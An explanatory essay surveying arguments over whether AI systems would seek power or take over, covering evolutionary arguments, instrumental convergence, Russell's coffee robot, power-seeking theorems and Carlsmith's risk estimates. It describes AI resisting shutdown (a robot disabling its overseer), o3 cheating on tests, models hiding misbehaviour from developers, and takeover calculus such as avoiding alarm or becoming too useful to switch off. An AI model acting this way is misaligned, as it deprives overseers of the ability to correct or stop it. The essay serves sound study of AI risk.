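Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador use evolution to argue against the rebellion picture in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has four steps:

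1. The drive to dominate evolved. For our primate ancestors, intelligence was a route to high rank and so to more offspring, which is why people now confuse intelligence with the wish to rule.
2. Intelligence does not supply goals. It is the ability to gain knowledge and use it in pursuit of a goal.
3. AI did not evolve, so it did not acquire a survival instinct.
4. AI will therefore serve whatever goals people give it, and will not want to take over.

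The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that reasoning and the urge to beat rivals come together in humans only because natural selection is competitive. He says a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, which happily cook themselves for people to eat. *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes* (Horgan, 2025) lists both Pinker and Wrangham among the scientists who think war is innate. Their view supports the argument about AI, since the more human violence owes to evolution, the less reason there is to expect it in something that did not evolve.

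LeCun and Zador use other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence does not itself produce a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males sometimes fight for access to females. If intelligence produced the wish to dominate, the females should have it too. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a few species. They also claim that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest, but they give no figures. Even a machine with a drive for rank would not necessarily kill, because frequent squabbling and killing do not go together in the primate data.

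The step about goals is also sound, and many people who fear AI accept it. They worry that power is useful for almost any goal. LeCun and Zador's argument removes one reason to expect a takeover, but it does not address this one.

The earlier steps do not show that AI will serve the goals people give it, because a system with no inherited drives could still end up with an aim that nobody intended. OpenAI's o3 did not need a survival instinct to cheat on its programming test, and the agent that went to the coin's old position was not trying to dominate anyone. LeCun and Zador do not claim that AI is safe, since they expect armed forces to use it as a weapon and say that robots might fight a third world war, though under human command.

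### Whether selection acts on AI as well

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the claim that AI did not evolve, arguing that evolution is already acting on it. On the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and that offspring resemble their parents, so it can happen without genes. AI models differ from one another, companies keep the successful ones and drop the rest, and new models inherit many features of old ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whatever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality.

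The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced mostly friendly animals. Blind selection usually produces selfishness, because the animals that leave the most offspring are those best at looking after themselves and their kin. A breeder can choose the meek ones instead. Owners put down dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, so aggression becomes a disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the dog's position, because people decide which models to build and release, and models such as GPT-4 do not produce successors by competing in the wild.

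Hendrycks could reply that companies in a race will not choose carefully. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. Competition can therefore favour safety when customers and laws reward it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. But for most of history, breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about genes. Their method was not entirely reliable, since some potato varieties unexpectedly turned out to be poisonous.

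Boudry and Friederich say that their reassurance would fail if AI "went feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds without human control. For that to happen, AI systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, with variations between copies, and compete for computing time and money. Over many generations, the winners would probably be the systems best at grabbing resources and avoiding being switched off. This could happen by accident, or someone could arrange it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines an army breeding the ultimate soldier in a walled park, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them.

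Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety while it lasts. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich count such systems as domesticated because people would still control which ones were made. The danger would then come from what those people wanted.

A system might also see what its developers want and pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is close to circular, because a system would already need selfish aims to have something to hide. For such deception to count as evolution, each generation would also have to be a little more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

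Their reply to Hendrycks is convincing, but the comparison with dogs is less comforting than it first appears. They quote Darwin as saying that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers also select for the behaviour they can see, which fits METR's warning that a model penalised for cheating can learn to hide it. This can happen without the model or any earlier version of it being selfish. The resulting system would misbehave out of sight, which is a form of misalignment but not a wish to dominate.

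Wrangham's work gives a second reason for caution. If he is right, humans are themselves a domesticated species, yet they are still very good at planned killing. He says that nobody knows how docility relates to planned aggression, if at all. Similarly, training a chatbot to stop insulting and threatening people does not necessarily change what it would do as an agent with a difficult goal and access to a company's servers. This is only an analogy, since a neural network has no counterpart to the brain wiring that Wrangham describes. Tests of how a model acts as an agent would be much better evidence than its politeness in conversation.

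### What a model can learn from human writing

Domesticated animals keep some wild behavior even after thousands of years of breeding. Human Progress, a website that published a popular version of the domestication argument, points out that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle struggle when people try to slaughter them. It says AI developers should aim for something more like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends its own best cuts to diners. In particular, an AI system should never resist being switched off or reprogrammed.

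An AI model has no wild ancestor with instincts, which should make this easier. But a language model inherits a lot from humans in another way, because its pre-training text includes war memoirs, ransom notes and arguments for revenge. A model could learn to produce violent or domineering behaviour from such text without natural selection ever having acted on it. LeCun and Zador's article does not address this possibility.

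A model that learns from text can learn how people behave and how they justify it. For example, it can learn what a blackmailer writes, what details make a threat believable, and when the victim is likely to give in. If the model controls an email account, it can send such a threat, and the victim would be harmed just as much even if the model felt nothing.

Much of what drives a human blackmailer would not carry over to a model. A model has no adrenaline or testosterone, no children to favour over other people's, and no place in a group that determines whether it finds a mate. The descriptions of fear in its training data are not fear itself, and they do not give it a body to protect. A man who resents his employer may act on that resentment years later, but a model that writes in the voice of a resentful employee may write in the voice of a contented one an hour later if the next request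 calls for it.

This difference is only partly reassuring. Post-training aims to give a model a consistent character across conversations, so if it reinforced a bad habit, the model could show that habit consistently too. An agent that works for days also accumulates a long record of its earlier steps, and a threat or lie in that record makes another more likely.

Writing probably conveys planned aggression better than impulsive aggression. A person who lashes out is responding to a racing heart and a raised fist, and writing captures little of either. A planned attack often begins with documents such as orders, maps and supply lists. So a model could learn a great deal about how to organise violence without having anything like the impulse that makes people hit each other.

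If war is an inherited drive, machines do not have it, because they do not have the genes. Ferguson's view that people invented war and passed it on is kinder to human nature but less reassuring about machines. If it is right, a machine that learns from human culture could pick up war in much the same way as people do. But on this view, people also learn peace. Ferguson lists customs that prevent wars, including marriage between groups, shared hunting and recognised ways of settling disputes, and human writing is full of those as well.

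Writing is also a distorted sample of human life. Ferguson complains that any discovery of an ancient killing makes headlines, while excavations that find no violence go unnoticed. Fiction has the same bias because violence makes a better plot than ordinary life. A model trained on such text may learn that conflicts usually end in violence, though most real ones do not. Developers can correct for this by choosing different text or through later training. Researchers have run experiments to test whether stories about evil AI in particular make models behave worse.

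### Species that people displaced

Another comparison with evolution, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, concerns what people have done to other species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

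Human Progress replies that humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection, and asks why an AI that is not would want to dominate or destroy anyone. That is a good answer to the idea that intelligence brings a desire to conquer. But people have endangered other animals without such a desire. The Xerces blue, a small butterfly that lived among the sand dunes of San Francisco, was extinct by the early 1940s after the city spread over the dunes. The builders wanted houses and streets, and most of them had probably never thought about the butterfly.

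Violence between species does not require hatred. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two occasions in Gabon when a large party of chimpanzees attacked a smaller number of gorillas and killed an infant. It discusses two main explanations, that the chimpanzees were hunting for food or that they were competing with the gorillas. This is a better comparison for AI than the figures on how often mammals kill their own kind, because people and machines might compete for land and electricity but would not compete for mates or for rank within a group.

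Cases like these show that a more capable party can destroy a weaker one without malice. It only has to need the same resources and be indifferent to the weaker party. The invented system in the first section, which covers the world's farmland with data centres, would harm people in this way.

The comparison is much less useful for judging how likely such an outcome is. Gorillas did not design humans, and they never had a chance to test early humans, discard the dangerous ones or train the rest to be considerate. Developers can do all of this with AI, though they may do it badly. Humans also spread across the world because they needed food and living space for growing families, but an AI system has no such needs unless its goals create them. The record of extinctions is therefore a reason to ask what an AI system is aiming at and what resources that would take, but neither question can be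 answered from that record.

### Which claims evolution bears on

The human capacity for anger and revenge comes from an evolutionary history that machines do not share, so there is no good reason to expect resentment to appear just because a system becomes more intelligent. If a model behaves in a hostile way, the hostility is more likely to have come from human writing or a fault in its training. Feral AI could be an exception, because many generations of unsupervised competition might produce something like an animal's aggression towards anyone who threatens it.

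The origins of human group loyalty weaken the claim that machines would side with one another. People and other animals favour their relatives for evolutionary reasons, and Ferguson describes human war as depending on a shared sense of "us versus them" that societies develop over time. A banking program and a delivery drone from rival companies have neither kinship nor a shared history. They would need some other reason to take the same side, such as being built from the same model or having goals that happened to be compatible.

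Evolution explains why an angry ape attacks in plain view, but it is little help in predicting whether a misaligned AI would revolt openly, use violence or exterminate people. A system pursuing a goal without anger would hide or fight depending on which worked better, and whether it killed anyone would depend on whether people were in its way.

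## Why a machine without hatred might seek power

LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument is a good reason not to expect machines with a drive to dominate. But a system without that drive could still seek power as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued as a means to another. A charity seeks money in this way without being greedy.

### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He says that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and stop others from changing their goals. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

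The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument from there to a takeover runs roughly as follows:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including one that people would reject.
2. For most final goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it survives, has plenty of resources and is free from interference.
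3. A capable system tends to do what makes its goal more likely to succeed.
4. So a capable system will probably seek survival, resources and freedom from interference, whatever its final goal.
5. People can switch systems off or alter them, and they control the resources.
6. So a capable system will probably try to take control away from people.

None of the premises mentions anger or a wish to rule. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and the last step.

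### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. He used it in a 2019 argument among several well-known researchers, which began when LeCun shared his and Zador's article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of that argument.

Russell described a simple world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a dislike of people, its best plan includes pressing the button, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

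LeCun replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once the coffee arrives, so its owner can switch it off then. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and he compared worrying about such a machine to worrying about cars without brakes. He added that designers could introduce new safeguards when problems appeared. He also argued that even a brilliant machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

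Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan. People might retaliate against a robot that was not all-powerful, and an all-powerful one would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best plan in the world he had defined, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent. Zador gave a good reason to doubt that it would use violence, but his force field would still leave people unable to control the robot.

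They also disagreed about how easily designers could avoid the problem. Russell said companies give machines the wrong objective all the time, for example by making social media systems maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped doing that several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. But the engineers had also corrected the objective, which supports LeCun as long as the system cannot resist correction.

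Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be if the remaining risk threatened humanity's existence.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that the participants had missed the real question of how likely seeking power is to be the best plan. Russell had described one case in which it is, and LeCun had pointed out ways to avoid such cases, but neither had shown how common they are.

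### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question mathematically, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward attached to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, the agent is very patient.

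Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state *s*, they calculate how well it could do from there under many different sets of rewards, and take the average:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward from the best policy. R(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the sets of rewards, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

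A small example shows why shutting down is often not an agent's best option. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. It stays in whichever end state it enters. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and continuing with probability 3/4. If continuing led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best 99 per cent of the time.

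Continuing also gives the agent more power under the formula. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single reward.

The theorem does not need random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 make continuing better. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action. They prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller.

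They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If Pac-Man is caught, the game ends in a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. So staying alive is best under most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of those reward schemes look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and that shutdown is a single state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents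 would gather resources at others' expense.

Even within the model, gaining power is sometimes a waste of time. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one route leads to a junction with access to three end states, while another leads more directly to two of them. The junction gives the agent more power, but the direct route is best two times out of three, because the agent's goal is usually one of those two states.

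### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. He says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

He then imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what it would do. In a one-off choice between any two acts with different consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. The example above gave 3/4 rather than 1/2 because the agent could continue first and pick the best of the three end states later. If chance picked the end state instead, continuing would be the better choice only half the time, assuming that high and low rewards were equally likely.

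Gallow similarly finds that when Sia faces a series of decisions, it tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. It also tends to favour acts with more predictable results and, in many decisions, acts that preserve its current desires. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence.

A preference for more choices can even work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives a round, it gets the same choice again. If its desires are random, Sia is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices. Gallow adds that eliminating humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick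 a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

One reply is that real AI systems won't have random desires. A random sample would include many that no customer would pay for, such as a desire to shut down at noon. Companies want agents that make money or finish long projects, and survival and resources help with those goals. One participant in the 2019 debate gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would make less if it were shut down and more if it became more powerful.

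This reply gives up the claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to seek power. The case for concern then depends on which goals systems actually acquire. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion and calls for empirical work on which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have. He also grants that an agent inclined to preserve its desires might not let people shut it down to change them.

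### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to mathematical arguments of this kind. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

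Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Far fewer people would want to rule the world. To predict a catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that AI systems lack such competing concerns or hold them too weakly to prevent it.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues do not show that AI agents would try to disempower people. Their result is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without trying to disempower anyone. An agent with more power in their sense is just better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save the whales.

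He also proposes an odd solution to the shutdown problem. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off. In the second case, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

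Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values does not show what the agent is likely to value. Suppose a man can help an old woman across the street or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him any more dangerous.

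These objections are convincing reasons not to treat the 3/4 as a forecast. They weaken Russell's argument less, because it does not depend on counting. The coffee robot would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids the off switch, which is that it could not get coffee in either case. Its behavior depends on its goal and on whether it has any other concerns, and the theorem is not about either.

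Thorstad thinks that training will usually provide those other concerns. He accepts that systems learn wrong goals. One agent, which lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and he expects models trained on most of human knowledge to do better. To test this, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would act like the machine in Russell's example, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

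However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. The cheating by OpenAI's o3 was far less serious than giving people cancer, but it showed that a model can describe what people want and still not do it.

### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected advanced systems to resist changes to their goals. A system that aims to calculate the digits of pi would calculate fewer of them if it let an engineer change its goal to producing paperclips, so it seems that a rational system would refuse.

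*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Ward, Semler and a colleague, 2025) rejects this reasoning. It argues that there is no moment at which giving up a goal counts as failing to pursue it. On this view, an agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. Before a system gives up the goal of calculating pi, it is working on that goal. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so ignoring pi is not irrational.

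A critic can answer that the system still has its old goal when it decides whether to accept. It can foresee that accepting will mean fewer digits, so accepting looks like a failure by that goal. Similarly, someone who wants to finish a novel would undermine that aim by taking a pill that removes all interest in writing.

Gallow's analysis supports the critic. In his example, Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to take the first. Sia could therefore end up taking the first prize with changed desires, or either prize with its original desires. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one Sia now prefers, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three.

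The objection also applies only to goal preservation. A system that did not mind having its goal changed could still avoid shutdown and gather resources for whatever goal it had at the time. But if Ward, Semler and their colleague are right, rationality alone would not make a system resist correction, and that would be useful to developers.

### Systems that learn their goals

Post-training rewards real models for particular kinds of behaviour, so their goals are not chosen at random. A system trained for a task seems more likely to aim at that task than at some random alternative. Gallow calls this a fair concern about Bostrom's argument, though he sets it aside to test the rest of the argument. Real models also do not search through every possible plan, so a model may never consider disabling its supervisors, even if doing so would be useful.

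One reply is that developers are trying to make systems better at planning. Turner and colleagues point out that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to bring a system's behaviour closer to the optimum. A company that sells an agent for month-long projects wants it to foresee obstacles and get round them, and a supervisor who might stop the project is one such obstacle.

A system might also seek power out of habit, without planning to. If more time, computing power or access to files helped with thousands of training tasks, training could strengthen a general tendency to get them. The cheating that o3 carried over from training is a small example of this.

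Training could equally strengthen a habit of stopping when told to. A model could also have a habit of asking for more computing power without having any plan to rule the world. Theory cannot settle which habits a particular model has learned. Tests of whether models resist being switched off are much better evidence.

### From useful power to seizing the world

For many goals, even a perfect planner would have no reason to seek much power. Gallow notes that if Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk from a shop as soon as possible, stockpiling resources or inventing new technology would only cause delay. At the other extreme, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

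A system would try to seize the world only if its goal were so large and long-lasting that more resources and time kept being useful. It would also have to care too little about people's wishes to be restrained by them. Finally, it would have to be capable of a takeover, with a good enough chance of success to justify the risk.

The chance of success that would justify a takeover attempt depends on what the system could achieve without one. Suppose a system could achieve 90 per cent of its goal by cooperating with people. A successful takeover would achieve 100 per cent, but if the takeover failed, people would switch the system off and it would achieve nothing. An attempt would then make sense only if its chance of success was above 90 per cent. If cooperation would achieve only 1 per cent of the goal, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. This example shows why an ambitious system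 whose goal people would never allow is more dangerous than an equally capable one with modest aims.

They also make some of LeCun's suggestions look more useful than they did in reply to the coffee robot. A robot whose goal ends when the coffee arrives has little to gain from a takeover. A second machine that guards against the robot makes a takeover less likely to succeed, provided the guard is trustworthy. Both precautions make a takeover attempt less worthwhile, so neither depends on the system being unable to think of one.

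### Seeking power without rebelling

If the argument from instrumental goals is sound, a machine could take power without hating anyone. So a system's lack of resentment is not a good reason to trust it with a large, open-ended goal.

The argument gives much less support to the idea of open, violent revolt. A system that wants freedom from interference has a good reason not to alarm the people who could interfere. Thorstad similarly points out that a system that wants to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans. Violence is also risky, because people may fight back and the fighting can destroy resources the system needs. The system might gain more by earning money or becoming too useful to switch off.

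The argument also does not give machines a reason to take the same side. Two systems with different goals may compete for the same chips and electricity unless they have something to gain from working together.

But a system that pursues only results has no aversion to force either. In Russell's imaginary world, the robot disables the person because pressing the button has no downside for it.

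## Whether an AI takeover is inevitable, likely or speculative

A system with a large, open-ended goal might have a reason to seize power, but that does not show how likely a takeover is. People who have studied the question put the likelihood anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to near-certainty. They disagree about whether developers will build systems capable of a takeover, what goals those systems will have, and whether people will notice a problem in time to fix it.

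### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the best-known case that disaster is almost certain in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The full claim, as quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. A superintelligence is a machine far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. The book does not predict that today's chatbots will kill everyone, and it leaves open the possibility of one day building a superintelligence safely by other methods.

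The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is possible. No law of physics makes brains the best thinkers there can be, and companies could get there faster by using AI to do AI research.
2. Developers do not understand what they are making. Nobody can simply read a system's aims from the numbers that training has set.
3. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee the intended aims. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide almost none.
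4. Very few of the aims that a system might end up with would be best served by leaving people alive and in charge.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. People would get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one.

Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider current AI development closer to alchemy than to science. They do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want, but they are almost certain it would not want what people want, because they think very few of the goals it could end up with would match. In the same way, someone who dials a random phone number can be almost sure of not reaching a particular friend without knowing who will answer.

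But developers deliberately shape a system's aims through training, which might bring them reasonably close to human ones. Developers may also get more than one attempt. If AI improves gradually, they will see failures in weaker systems first and survive them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a safety method can work on every system too weak to take over and still fail on the first one strong enough. This possibility is a good reason to think the danger is serious, but it does not make failure nearly certain.

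### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six claims and gives each a probability. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six will be true by 2070.

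| Claim | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
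| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 1%** | **about 17%** |

Only the first column of figures is Carlsmith's. The other two lower or raise his first five figures by 15 percentage points, to show how much the total depends on them. Fifteen points is a modest disagreement about events decades away, but it makes the higher total 18 times the lower one. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also says that his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

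Carlsmith is particularly unsure about the third claim. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can limit both those circumstances and the system's abilities. He expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, unless a system deliberately hides them. He thinks such deception is possible but requires a fairly specific set of motives.

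The fifth claim goes much further than the fourth. Six storms like Hurricane Katrina would do about a trillion dollars of damage, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of the world. People might respond to the damage by fixing the problem, but Carlsmith doubts they would do so reliably, because careful companies might lose business to careless ones and countries are bad at coordinating.

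Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic reduction in how good humanity's future could realistically be. His 5 per cent estimate therefore covers futures in which people survive but hold no power, as well as those in which AI kills everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone has already built the dangerous system, so it makes sense to drop Carlsmith's first two claims when comparing his view with theirs. That leaves him with an estimate of about 10 per cent. They still differ partly because Yudkowsky and Soares have a more powerful machine in mind. The rest of the gap comes mainly from disagreement over Carlsmith's third and fifth claims, about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover from a failure.

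### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any claim a probability close to 100 per cent, so dividing an event into enough steps makes it look unlikely. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent. The number of steps is also partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out a closely related argument, treats a system having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate steps.

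It is also hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's fifth claim assumes that AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power, so safety tests have failed and companies have released systems they should have kept back. People in that world might be much closer to losing control than we would guess today. If the probability of the fifth claim were 70 per cent instead of 40, the overall probability would be 9 per cent.

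Carlsmith discusses these objections himself and replies that a single overall guess can be just as misleading, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept the figures consistent with his earlier ones. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six claims were false, and would add a percentage point or two for this.

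Multiplying the probabilities also makes near-certainty hard to justify. Carlsmith's last four claims would have to average almost 99 per cent each to give a total of 95 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these claims are not really separate, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would make all the others true. If so, the total depends almost entirely on whether present methods would give a superintelligence the wrong aims.

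Another approach is to use a range for each step instead of a single figure. Bates takes this approach in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, and his best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very high values can pull up the average even if most are low. This is a more careful way to handle uncertainty than multiplying single figures, but choosing the ranges is still a matter of judgement.

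### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole picture of a superintelligence escaping control is mistaken. They set out their alternative, which compares AI to electricity, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They complain that both hopeful and gloomy forecasts treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology*, 2025).

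*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the world slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. It also predicts that people will remain in control and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. It describes this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and gives no probabilities. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, the paper regards superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

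If they are right about the pace, people will have time to discover faults before they depend on AI for anything vital. An AI system also cannot misuse a power grid it isn't connected to. But the argument about superintelligence is less effective against Carlsmith's, which only requires systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people could rely on controlling AI without aligning it.

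Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which is mainly about people misusing AI. They agree that misuse is a real danger, and that an attacker can do harm without waiting for companies to adopt the technology. But they still oppose drastic restrictions on AI companies. They argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions would gain little time and governments would have to keep tightening them. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by paying people to report security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic biological material.

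Like a human attacker, a misaligned AI agent that already has internet access would not have to wait for a hospital to reorganise its work before breaking into the hospital's computers. So slow adoption of AI is a better reason to expect gradual changes in employment than to expect safety from such an agent. Better computer security would help whether or not a person sent the intruder.

### Amodei's middle position

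Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees both with people who think disaster is inevitable and with those who see nothing to worry about. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers what would happen if powerful AI were like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried, so the question is whether it would choose to.

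Amodei says pessimists who expect training to make seeking power a general habit mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, predictions about AI from first principles often fail, however neat they sound. He also says real models do not seem to pursue a single goal at any cost. They pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their pre-training text, and post-training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model does not have to work out the means itself.

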